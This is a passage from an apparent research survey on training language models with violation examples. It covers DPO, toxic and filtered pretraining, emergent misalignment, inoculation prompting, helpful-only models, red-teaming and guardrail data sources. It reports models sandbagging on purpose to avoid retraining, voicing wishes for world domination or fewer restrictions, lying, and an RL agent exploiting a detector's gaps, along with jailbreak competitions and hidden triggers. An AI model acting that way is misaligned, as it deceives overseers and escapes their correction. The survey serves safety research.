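Recent direct comparisons favor training on pairs over imitation for immediate safety, with some exceptions. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) reports that imitation kept the text fluent but improved safety only a little, that DPO improved safety but made the text worse, and that imitation followed by DPO did well on both. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) also found that DPO initially made three language models safer than imitation did, but the models lost much of that safety after further ordinary fine-tuning.

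Results are similar for robots that follow written instructions. In *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), a control model that imitated only safe, successful runs was safe in about 86% of episodes. DPO on pairs of safe and unsafe successes from the same starting position did better on average, with fewer training steps. But the pairs had to be balanced across tasks, because sampling them uniformly made two tasks less safe. Only DPO trained on unsafe runs, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the loss function from the effect of the violations.

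DPO can also fail entirely. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three attempts to use it on a small Brazilian-Portuguese model, none of which stopped the model from fulfilling harmful requests. The model was then trained to imitate safe answers instead. The paper's explanation is that DPO measures the probabilities of two complete, fixed texts, while the model's behavior depends heavily on the first token it chooses. If "Sure" remains the most likely opening, the model may never reach the refusal, even though training has made that refusal relatively more probable.

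The source of the preferred answers matters as well. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compared refusals written by people with refusals the model wrote under instruction. The human refusals were improbable text for the model, and training toward them raised its refusal rate too far and made it forget other abilities. Training toward its own refusals didn't have these side effects. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* similarly found that models retained safety better when the preferred answers were natural and helpful, and Duan and colleagues used self-generated anchors. Si and colleagues, however, found that reasons written by GPT-4 reduced over-refusal more than reasons written by the pretrained models. A model probably learns more easily from its own text, but that may not make up for poor reasoning.

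*When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) varies the training pairs while keeping DPO the same. One type of adversarial request succeeded against a small Qwen model 24.0% of the time after training on 1,000 high-quality pairs, compared with 25.0% after 5,000 ordinary pairs and 33.3% after 500. On Llama-3.1-8B, a filtered set of 5,406 contrasting pairs also beat the larger original collection. Better pairs can evidently replace many more ordinary ones, but they don't eliminate over-refusal. A Qwen model trained with DPO had an over-refusal rate of 69%, which fell to 32% after further fine-tuning on harmless data.

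## Side effects of training on forbidden material

During pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of documents, mostly from the web. These documents usually include a lot of text that the model must never produce. Many developers filter the collection before training. *Command A* (2025), a report on a language model for businesses, describes removing websites known for sexual content and then running a classifier over the rest. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and sensitive personal data. However, a model that has never been trained on forbidden material may be worse at recognizing it.

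### Adding toxic text on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether training on toxic text could make a model easier to correct later. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open language model, from scratch on the same clean web text plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25% in five-point steps, and the training sets ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained each version twice.

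Their reasoning is geometric. A network seems to represent a concept such as toxicity as a direction in the space of its internal activity. It has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles to one another. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept i as

E_i = max |v_i · v_j| over all other concepts j,

where each v is a direction of length 1. The value is 0 if the concept is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them.

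Suppose a two-dimensional model represents toxicity as (1, 0) and medical vocabulary as (0.8, 0.6), so their entanglement is 0.8. A developer makes the model less toxic by subtracting 5 units along the toxicity direction. This also lowers the medical signal by 5 × 0.8 = 4, so the assistant may become polite but no longer be useful to a pharmacist. If medical vocabulary were at (0.1, 0.995) instead, the same correction would lower the medical signal by only 0.5.

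A concept that is rare in the training data tends to be represented close to another concept. In a toy network with 12 concepts and four dimensions, the entanglement of a rare concept fell sharply as the researchers added training data for that concept.

The Olmo models showed a weaker version of this. Simple classifiers that read attention heads, small components of the network, detected toxic text about one percentage point more accurately on average in the model whose training data was 25% toxic than in the model trained on clean data. The first model also had more heads from which a classifier could detect toxic text with high accuracy. This matters because the correction method, called steering, shifts the activity of only 30 chosen heads while the model writes.

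The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% toxic text. Each cell gives the toxicity of the model's output on two sets of prompts, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts, followed by its loss on ordinary text. Lower is better for all three.

| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | With 10% toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 / 31.15 / 2.60 | 49.50 / 46.08 / 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful output | 32.12 / 31.00 / 2.62 | 29.07 / 24.84 / 2.62 |
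| Weak steering | 36.30 / 24.83 / 2.63 | 16.25 / 20.09 / 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 / 20.41 / 2.72 | 8.19 / 14.28 / 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 / 13.33 / 2.88 | 2.63 / 7.11 / 3.23 |
| Imitation fine-tuning | 39.27 / 28.00 / 2.68 | 37.62 / 25.78 / 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.86 / 29.67 / 2.71 | 27.45 / 13.02 / 2.73 |

Without treatment, the model that had read 4chan was clearly more toxic. With every treatment, it ended up less toxic than the clean model.

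The steering results overstate the advantage, because the same strength of steering did more damage to the model trained with toxic data. That model with medium steering and the clean model with strong steering had similar losses (2.85 and 2.88). In that comparison, the model trained with toxic data was much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.19 against 19.82) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.28 against 13.33). The DPO result is more convincing, since toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts fell from 29.67 to 13.02 with almost no difference in loss.

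Li and colleagues also tried 200 adversarial prompts on the strongly steered models. The prompts succeeded 46% of the time against the clean model and 38.5% of the time against the model trained on forbidden material, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Above 10%, the steered models became more toxic again, and the best proportion might be different for a larger model. The clean text had also already been filtered, whereas ordinary web text contains some abuse. The experiment is therefore better evidence against removing all toxic text than for adding more.

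### Filtering harmful text out

In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues scored web text for harmfulness from 0 (safe) to 5 and pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different selections of it. Every model then had safety fine-tuning that included harmful requests, after which almost none of them fulfilled such requests. This changed after further fine-tuning on harmless math problems, which tends to erode safety training. The table shows the results after the math fine-tuning.

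| Pretraining text | Harmful requests fulfilled |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only text scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Adding rewritten versions of harmful text | 33.6% |
| Adding refusals | 25.1% |
| Adding moral education | 20.0% |
| Full method, with a marker on harmful text | 8.4% |

The rewritten text kept the subject but explained what was wrong. For example, a web page listing a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. The refusals and moral lessons came from the most harmful text. The marker was a special token inserted at random points in harmful passages. As the model wrote, a search procedure checked how likely each continuation was to produce the marker next and discarded the half most likely to produce it. The marker had to be there from the start, because introducing it only during fine-tuning left the rate at about 30%.

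Maini and colleagues attribute the rise from 38.8% to 43.8% to the fact that a model which has never seen unsafe patterns can't learn how to respond to them. But every model saw harmful requests during fine-tuning, and the safest text also covered fewer facts, so the rise could have other causes. The later rows are stronger evidence because each addition brought forbidden subject matter back into training with some indication that it was bad, and each reduced the rate.

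O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) had much more success with filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. They wanted a model that didn't know the biology most useful for making weapons, and they tested for this knowledge with questions on related but fairly harmless topics. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. The strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents.

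The filtered models did no better than chance on questions where they had to assess each answer separately. They apparently lost no knowledge outside biology. They also resisted relearning the subject through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, whereas earlier safeguards usually failed within several hundred steps.

Even this approach needed examples of the forbidden material to build its filters, though not to train the model. Another language model compiled the blocklist from 24,453 documents on the subject, and a second filter, which checked flagged documents less strictly, learned partly from examples labeled by experts.

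The researchers also tried adding deliberately false biology, hoping the models would learn errors instead of facts. This gave no clear improvement over filtering alone and often raised the models' scores on the questions they were supposed to fail.

### How to do harm and what counts as harm

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small number of documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to comply with harmful requests. They also tested the *Safety Pretraining* models and found that filtering didn't consistently make them harder to retrain toward harm.

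Removing forbidden material from training data works better against violations that require specialized knowledge. Forging a prescription convincingly requires knowledge of the paper, codes and signatures involved. If a developer removes every document that explains these, a pharmacy assistant can't help a forger much, even if it is willing to. But disclosing a patient's medicines to a landlord only requires reading a list aloud. If the developer removed every account of a privacy breach, the assistant could still do this, and it would lose much of the material from which it could learn that the disclosure is wrong.

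A developer can try to remove instructions for a harmful act from the training data and keep discussion of why the act is harmful. A blocklist can't reliably separate the two, because a history of bioterrorism uses many of the same words as a laboratory manual. O'Brien and colleagues didn't test whether their filtered models could still recognize a dangerous request, and the models had no chat training that would have let them refuse one.

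A model can also get withheld knowledge from its prompt. When the researchers gave the filtered models a scientific abstract containing the answer, the models answered well. An assistant that can search the web may therefore need a rule about dangerous information even if it learned none in training.

### Narrow imitation with broad effects

Fine-tuning a model on violations can make it misbehave on subjects far from those in the examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which the assistant supplied code with security holes and didn't mention them. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional misalignment* that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Models trained on secure answers to the same tasks didn't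 show it.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect by training GPT-4o on bad advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and gave each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer. Training on either kind of wrong answer in any field made the model broadly misaligned, while training on the correct answers did not. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

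"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" proposes that a model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, some of them malicious, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the malicious ones. The paper reports a feature in GPT-4o's internal activity that responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this feature made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models less misaligned.

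A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a model behaves like a careful programmer 99% of the time and a malicious one 1% of the time. The careful programmer writes insecure code in 1% of tasks, and the malicious one in 50%, so the malicious programmer is 50 times as likely to produce an insecure example. One such example raises the odds of malice from 1:99 to about 1:2, and a second raises them to about 25:1. Fine-tuning rewards whatever makes the examples more likely, and a malicious character makes all 6,000 more likely, though fine-tuning doesn't literally perform this calculation.

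That character would also give bad answers about medicine and money, even though the training data never mention them.

### Why labeling a violation differs from imitating it

Training a model to label the same insecure code has a different effect. A careful programmer and a malicious one could both spot the flaw, but only the careful one would reliably report it, so training a model to write "this code is insecure" doesn't favor the malicious character. A classifier that outputs only a score isn't trained to write code at all. Penalizing the insecure answer makes that answer less likely, which should also disfavor the malicious character, although penalties have the side effects described in the previous section.

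Pretraining on toxic text also teaches a model by imitation, and it made the Olmo models more toxic. But during pretraining the model learns to predict many kinds of author, including forum users, while in Betley's experiment every bad answer came from the assistant itself. This difference may explain why developers can undo much of the harm from toxic pretraining text by later training the assistant to behave differently.

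Emergent misalignment doesn't require harmful examples. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on odd tastes in art, music and literature, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos (*Inoculation Prompting*, 2025). This produced some emergent misalignment, while training on popular tastes didn't. The model may associate unusual preferences with an unpleasant character, or there may be another connection that nobody has identified.

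### Failed replications

Emergent misalignment is less widespread than the first results suggested. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) compared the effects of training on insecure and secure code in 12 open models, all but one of which were trained twice. Only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, were significantly more misaligned after training on insecure code in both runs. Three gave inconsistent results, and the other seven showed no reliable increase.

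The training data may explain some of the differences. Llama-3.3-70B was one of the models that didn't become misaligned after training on insecure code. But *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training the same model on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Wang and colleagues also found that bad advice had a larger effect than bad code.

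Newer models may be more resistant to these side effects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight open models and found that the two most recent, Gemma 4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, were the least susceptible, although newer models weren't consistently better across the group. Deception increased in all eight. They also became less coherent, so some of their bad answers may reflect lost ability rather than misalignment.

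The effect also varies between questions within a single model. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could partly predict, from the model's internal activity before the narrow fine-tuning, which questions would get misaligned answers afterward.

### Good examples can hide the problem

Adding good examples corrects the misalignment very well on standard tests. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on only 120 secure examples, which reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. When they mixed good and bad examples from the start, misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers, or 75% of the code, were bad.

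Dubiński and colleagues found that such models can still misbehave when a question resembles the bad training data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model never gave a misaligned answer to the ordinary test questions. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user mentioned a road trip.

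They also trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mix was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time under standard conditions. With a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) to format answers like code, the rate was 25.0%. When only 20% of the mix was insecure code, the rate with that prompt was still 22.3%.

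Training on good examples afterward did better than mixing them in. After 10,000 helpful conversations, the rate with the coding prompt was only 0.41%, but that was still about ten times the rate without it. The good examples seem to have taught the model good behavior that depends partly on the prompt. This is a familiar problem with surface cues, since the rule "fish means poison" fits the recipes as well as a general rule about safety.

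### Asking for the bad behavior during training

Another possible remedy is to change the request that precedes the forbidden material. In one of Betley's control experiments, the answers contained the same insecure code, but the users asked for it, for example to teach a security class. Models trained on this version passed the standard tests for emergent misalignment.

In the earlier calculation, a careful programmer given such a request would be as likely as a malicious one to write the insecure code. The examples then provide no evidence about which character is writing, so the odds stay at 1 to 99.

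Inoculation prompting applies this idea to any fine-tuning data with an unwanted trait. The developer includes an instruction requesting the trait in every training example and leaves it out when people use the model. Tan and colleagues illustrate this with math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Training on these answers normally teaches a model both habits. When the training examples included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", GPT-4.1 later answered in English but still often used capitals.

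Adding the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training greatly reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code, cheating on tasks and odd tastes, while the models still learned the narrow behavior in each dataset. A prompt that specifically mentioned subtle errors in code also worked. A similar prompt that didn't mention the errors had no such effect, so changing the prompt between training and use isn't enough.

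In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on four other problems. In one, they trained a small Qwen model on about 24,000 replies from a Reddit debating forum, chosen for being both persuasive and toxic. Four of the five instructions they tried, including one asking for "a very mean and disrespectful response", made the trained model less toxic than adding a safety instruction only at the time of use. The replies also became slightly more persuasive.

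The fifth instruction, which asked for a response that would trigger a moderation system, didn't work. In another test, where the model learned to agree with users' math, changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" made the instruction much less effective. Before training, a developer can screen instructions by measuring how strongly each one brings out the bad behavior in the model. The correlation between this measure and success ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 in four settings, but the measure failed for a base model that didn't follow instructions.

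Inoculation can also leave hidden triggers. The inoculation instruction may bring the behavior back, and Dubiński and colleagues found that even harmless prompts could do so. After inoculation with the "evil assistant" prompt, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under instructions such as "You are a direct, honest assistant", which had no such effect on the original model. Training on the educational version of the insecure code also left a trigger. When questions came with a similar educational note, 7.1% of the trained GPT-4.1's answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o.

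Training a model on its own answers reduced misalignment but did not eliminate it. In a test with deliberately false trivia answers, repeating the inoculation prompt produced misaligned answers 11.6% of the time when GPT-4.1 had written the training answers, and 21.6% when another model had. Harmless variants of the prompt had no effect when GPT-4.1 had written the training answers. This matters in practice because Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in reinforcement learning for its production models, where the model also learns from its own answers.

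### Models trained to fulfill every request

Some developers train "helpful-only" models, which fulfill any request, however harmful. They need such models to test for dangerous abilities, since an ordinary model might refuse to answer. The training data consist of violations for the model to imitate, so training these models is a practical test of how far the side effects spread.

Helpful-only models vary in how misaligned they are. Wang and colleagues measured a misalignment score of 7% for a helpful-only GPT-4o, which came from a few narrow problems, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. Khursheed, Sosis and Roger (2026) examined five other helpful-only models in *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*. Jinx, a version of Qwen3-32B, was often severely misaligned, and its responses sometimes included a wish for world domination. Responses from a helpful-only Claude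 Sonnet 4 occasionally included a wish for fewer restrictions. The helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 still refused some harmful requests.

Several models also expressed regret after giving a harmful answer, and most still fulfilled harmful requests when a system prompt told them to refuse. A model that simply followed instructions would have obeyed the prompt. These models seem to have lost the habit of refusing without learning when their developers wanted them to refuse.

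To test whether the training was responsible, Khursheed and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models to fulfill harmful requests, with math problems mixed in to preserve their abilities. The models showed many of the same faults, and misalignment generally grew as training continued. As a control, the researchers replaced the harmful examples with the same amount of harmless data and saw no severe misalignment.

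The researchers then wrote a constitution describing how a helpful-only model should behave and added conversations about it to the training. Some versions also trained on synthetic documents based on the constitution. These models still fulfilled harmful requests, but they were less misaligned, rarely expressed regret about their answers and were better at refusing when told to. To look for hidden triggers, the researchers asked the models about power after a series of harmful requests. Misalignment rose slightly in the models trained on the synthetic documents, but stayed well below the level in other helpful-only models.

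The improvement fits the *Safety Pretraining* results, where explanations helped more than exposure alone. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports a related effect in ordinary safety training. Two models first trained on documents about different rules learned different values from identical fine-tuning examples.

But explaining the rules didn't stop the constitutional models from often agreeing with users' delusions, despite training meant to prevent it. The versions trained on documents also did badly on purpose more often in an arithmetic test when they had information suggesting that a high score would lead to retraining.

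## Where violation examples come from

Developers get violation examples by paying people to provoke violations, having a language model write examples, collecting complaints, or stopping an act just before it happens. Each source misses some kinds of violation, and collecting the examples can do harm. For a few prohibitions, possessing the examples is illegal.

### Paid attackers

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its failures. In 2022 Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic published *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, along with 38,961 attacks by 324 American crowdworkers. Each worker talked to a model and tried to make it produce something harmful. At every turn the model gave two replies and the worker kept the more harmful one. At the end the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. Each choice marked one reply as better and the other as worse, and the researchers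 could use these pairs to train other models.

About 50 of the workers wrote roughly four-fifths of the attacks, so the collection mostly reflects their ideas. Crowdworkers also aren't experts, and many couldn't have told whether an answer about chemistry was dangerous or just wrong. Even the reviewers often disagreed about whether an attack had succeeded.

Later programs are larger and pay for results. In a 2025 public competition described by Andy Zou and colleagues, participants tried to make 22 AI agents in 44 realistic settings break specific policies, such as a ban on unauthorized data access. They submitted 1.8 million attacks, and just over 60,000 worked. The other 97% show what people attempt but contain no forbidden behavior by the agent.

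Reading this material can harm people. Ganguli and colleagues warned their workers about the content and told them to stay within what they could tolerate. Conditions elsewhere have been much worse. Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* in January 2023 that Kenyan workers labeling descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for an OpenAI detector took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour. All four workers he interviewed said the job had mentally scarred them.

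Publishing the data creates another risk. Anthropic released its attacks so that other researchers could build defenses, but anyone can also train a model to imitate the harmful replies. Researchers often do this with BeaverTails, a public collection built to make models safer, when they study how fine-tuning removes a model's safeguards.

### Violations written from rules

A language model can write examples of violations much faster than people can provoke them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, describes detectors trained mainly on text generated this way. The process starts with a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what is forbidden, such as recipes for mustard gas, and what is allowed, such as recipes for mustard.

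A model expands each entry into many specific requests and writes answers to them. Other steps translate the text into different languages and rewrite it in the styles attackers use to disguise requests. The developers then train one classifier on the requests and another on the answers. The second classifier scores an answer as the model writes it, so it can stop the answer partway through.

Each example gets its label from the entry that produced it, so nobody has to read and sort the text. The allowed entries matter as much as the forbidden ones because they can describe cases that are only just allowed. A pharmacy could list "disclosing a patient's medicines to a landlord" as forbidden and "handing a filled prescription to a friend who asks for it by the patient's name" as allowed. It could then get thousands of examples of each, while an archive of real calls might contain no examples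 of either.

In an estimated 3,000 hours of attacks on an early version of the system, none of the 183 participants found one method that made the guarded model answer all ten forbidden questions. But this version refused far too many harmless requests to be usable. On a test of 10,000 machine-written attacks, an improved version cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It raised the refusal rate for real users' requests by 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more computation.

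The 4.4% is probably an optimistic estimate of how the system would do against people, since models wrote the test attacks as well as the training data. In February 2025 Anthropic put a guarded model online for about a week and invited the public to try to make it answer eight levels of questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it, and four passed every level. Anthropic paid the winners $55,000 in total.

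A developer can change the rules easily by editing the constitution and generating new data. But the model won't generate examples of a violation that nobody thought to describe, however much text it writes. The model also has to comply with requests to write violations, so Anthropic used a helpful-only model.

### Old violations in new formats

Researchers can also rewrite old violations instead of collecting new ones. A detector trained on chat messages can fail when the same violation appears in a software agent's log. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 harmful and harmless cases, some clear and some difficult, from four public collections, including BeaverTails. They had a language model rewrite each case as a longer conversation, a log of one agent using tools, and a log of several agents working together. A request for a neighbor's medicines might become a log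 in which an agent opens the neighbor's file and emails it to the user.

They used this data to fine-tune a small detector with 0.6 billion parameters. Besides learning the labels, the detector learned to represent different versions of the same case in similar ways, and to be less confident when it labeled those versions differently. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of violations caught (100 is perfect). None of the three tests uses the same format or rules as the training data.

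| Test | Before training | Trained on labels alone | Full method | Best specialized detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench (agent logs) | 9.8 | 46.7 | 66.4 | 71.1 |
| PolicyGuardBench (stated policies) | 4.3 | 55.0 | 64.8 | 87.6 |
| DynaBench (user-written policies) | 56.7 | 65.5 | 74.9 | 75.5 |

The full method raised scores by 45 points on average, and about 32 of those came from training on the rewritten cases. Scores on ordinary chat messages barely changed. This is a very good result for 1,000 recycled cases, although a detector built for one format still did better on that format. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that the rewritten logs may be simpler than real ones. The logs also carry over any biases in the original collections.

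The researchers used an "uncensored" model to write the harmful logs because an ordinary one might have refused, and they discuss this choice openly. The resulting data contain harmful instructions and unsafe scenarios, and attackers could study the finished detector to learn how to evade it. For any release, the researchers recommend documentation, warnings and access controls "when needed", which leaves a lot to the judgment of whoever releases the data. They also plan to release the data publicly.

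### Complaints from users

Users run into violations that no attacker or rule-writer thought of, particularly where the rule depends on local custom. But users report few of these violations, and some reports are wrong. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich et al., 2026) introduces a way to learn from such reports without retraining the detector, a language model that allows or refuses each action an agent proposes. Instead, LiSA gives the detector a growing set of written rules to consult.

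Each night, in effect, a second model turns the new reports into broad rules. One rule was that sharing public information is appropriate even for people in confidential jobs. When similar cases have opposite labels, the system also writes narrower rules for each side. For instance, coworkers may share information for routine coordination, but not a client's insurance details without a clear need to know. When a new case arrives, the system retrieves the rules closest to it in meaning and adds them to the detector's instructions.

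A broad rule based on one mistaken complaint could cause many errors, so the system waits for evidence. It counts the cases that support a rule, s, and those that contradict it, c, and calculates

Confidence = the δ-quantile of Beta(1 + s, 1 + c).

The Beta distribution describes how reliable the rule might be given those counts, and the quantile is a cautious estimate from its lower end. With δ at 0.1, a rule with one supporting case and no contradictions has a confidence of only 0.32. With 20 supporting cases the confidence is 0.90, and a single contradiction then lowers it to 0.83. A broad rule reaches the detector only if its confidence is above a threshold, which the developer can set separately for rules for allowing and rules for refusing. The narrow rules skip this check because they are there to show the detector that similar cases have been both allowed and refused.

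Kim and colleagues simulated several days of use with two sets of privacy cases and one set of harmful requests to agents. At the end of each day, the system received the correct labels for cases it had got wrong. In some runs, they flipped 10% or 20% of those labels. The table shows the final F1 scores on separate test cases, averaged over the two verdicts, where 1 is perfect.

| Method | Correct reports | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
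|---|---|---|---|
| No learning from reports | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Retrieving similar past cases (Synapse) | 0.891 | 0.878 | 0.863 |
| Broad rules only (ReasoningBank) | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |

Broad rules extend both the benefit of a correct report and the damage of a wrong one to many cases. Storing individual cases limits both. The confidence check accounts for most of LiSA's robustness. With 20% of labels flipped, LiSA without the check scored 0.854, no better than the method that uses only broad rules. When reports were correct, removing the check barely changed the average score, while removing the narrow rules lowered it from 0.962 to 0.931.

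The flipped labels are a strange model of bad reports, however. The system received labels only for its mistakes, and there are only two possible verdicts, so a flipped label always endorsed the detector's error. A real user is more likely to complain about a correct decision, as a landlord might when the assistant won't read him the list. The experiment didn't test such complaints, or false complaints coordinated by a group of users.

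The simulation also treats both kinds of error as equally likely to be reported. A patient who is wrongly refused her own records knows it at once. If the assistant gives her records to her landlord, the landlord has no reason to complain and she may never find out. A detector trained on such reports would get many examples of over-prohibition and few of missed violations, and might gradually become too permissive. A higher threshold for rules that allow an action would slow this down, but missed violations would still be underreported.

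### Stopping the act, or imagining it

Complaints arrive after the harm, but a person can check each action of a robot or software agent before it takes effect. William Saunders and colleagues tested this with Atari games in *Trial without Error* (2017). A person watched a learning agent play and blocked any action that would cause a "catastrophe", such as shooting the agent's own shelters in Space Invaders. The system then substituted a safe action and penalized the agent. Each blocked action became a violation example and every other action an allowed one, without any catastrophe occurring. After about four hours, a classifier trained on the person's decisions took over the blocking.

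The classifier prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders, where the rules were simple. In Road Runner, the agent learned to lose lives on purpose because staying on the first level earned it more points. The classifier made these catastrophes rarer but didn't stop them, since the agent kept finding situations that the classifier misjudged. Rewarding an agent for getting past a detector trains it to find the detector's gaps, even if nobody intends that.

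The labor is the bigger obstacle. If a person needs t seconds to check an action, a share ρ of actions are violations, and the classifier needs N examples of them, the total time is

tN / ρ.

If a check takes 0.8 seconds, one action in 10,000 is a violation, and 1,000 examples are enough, the person would have to watch for about 2,200 hours. The better the agent already behaves, the longer this takes. Saunders and colleagues concluded that their version wouldn't scale to harder environments. The method also depends on the person recognizing a violation before it happens, which is easy when a paddle approaches a forbidden zone but not when an agent drafts an email to someone who might not be the patient's daughter.

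In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Siddharth Reddy and colleagues (2019) collected violation examples without waiting for violations to happen. Their method trains a model of how the environment responds to actions, then uses it to generate short simulated runs that would be informative for a user to rate. Some of these runs are predicted to be very good or very bad. Others are unlike the training data or get conflicting predictions from several networks. The user can therefore label a simulated car leaving the road before any real one has done so. Counterfactual KKT, by contrast, infers the labels of its simulated runs from the task's reward.

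Reddy and colleagues tested the method with simulated users on a navigation task and a racing game. Matthew Rahtz and colleagues (2022) then used human contractors in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*. The contractors supplied safe runs, the system learned from them to predict the video an agent would see, and the contractors then rated runs that the system generated. The resulting agent collected objects in a 3D world with about a tenth as much unsafe behavior as one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. This is encouraging, but a model learned from safe runs has the least data about the unsafe events that labelers most need to see.

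### Material that is illegal to hold

None of these sources can be used as usual for child sexual abuse material, because the examples themselves are illegal. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026) explains that it is illegal in the UK to make, possess or distribute such images, including AI-generated ones. A company therefore can't pay red teamers to produce them or have a model generate a training set.

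Detectors of known images get around this with digital fingerprints, which are codes calculated from a file. Software can compare fingerprints without anyone seeing the picture. British police keep a database of millions of files found in investigations, and border officers can check a phone against it in about 15 seconds. The officer gets an alert but doesn't see the image. According to the UK government, the scan can't detect an image that isn't yet in the database, a limit it shares with the auditor that looks up acts in a list of violations.

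Fingerprints can also help clean training data. In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory used them, along with other methods, to find more than 3,000 entries suspected of linking to child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a public index of web images used to train image generators. Child-protection organizations, which are allowed to examine such material, confirmed about a thousand of them.

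Developers can train a detector to recognize new images by using legal material for most of the training and doing the last step where the illegal material is lawfully kept. Paulo Vitorino and colleagues (2018) trained a network first on general photographs, then on adult pornography, and finally on seized images with the cooperation of the Brazilian Federal Police. Few developers have a partner like that, and outsiders can't easily check the results because they can't have the test data.

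Demand for such detectors is about to grow in the UK. Martin (2026), in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*, reports that the regulator Ofcom will require large platforms to detect abuse images that nobody has fingerprinted, but only in publicly shared content. The rules would take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them.

Testing whether an image generator will produce child sexual abuse material poses a different problem, because a successful test creates the forbidden image. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove this material from the internet, pointed out that testers risked committing an offense if a model produced such an image inadvertently (IWF, 2025). As a result, most companies had to rely on "indirect and imperfect methods", according to *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, from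 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). A tester can check, for example, whether a model will generate adult sexual content, but has to guess what that implies about the prohibited kind. AISI's description of possession as illegal "in all contexts" was accurate for developers but is slightly overstated, since the police database exists and the law has defenses for bodies such as Ofcom and the intelligence agencies.

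The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* is meant to change this. It became law on 29 April 2026, as Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026) notes, and its sections on testing came into force on 29 June. Those sections let the Secretary of State, a government minister, make regulations that create a defense for people whom the minister has authorized. A tester is protected only once those regulations exist and the tester has an authorization under them.

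The power covers offenses including making and possessing indecent images of children, possessing extreme pornography and sharing intimate images without consent. The regulations may attach conditions, charge fees and make it a crime to breach a condition. When ministers announced the plan in November 2025, they named AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as likely testers, according to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. AISI expects a small number of organizations to be authorized. It is working with the Home Office on conditions that would keep images from leaking, limit what testers may do and protect their wellbeing.

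The same act creates an offense of making, possessing or supplying a tool made or adapted to generate child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. That offense was still not in force in August 2026. The testing defense can cover it, so an authorized tester could eventually examine such a tool as well as an ordinary model.

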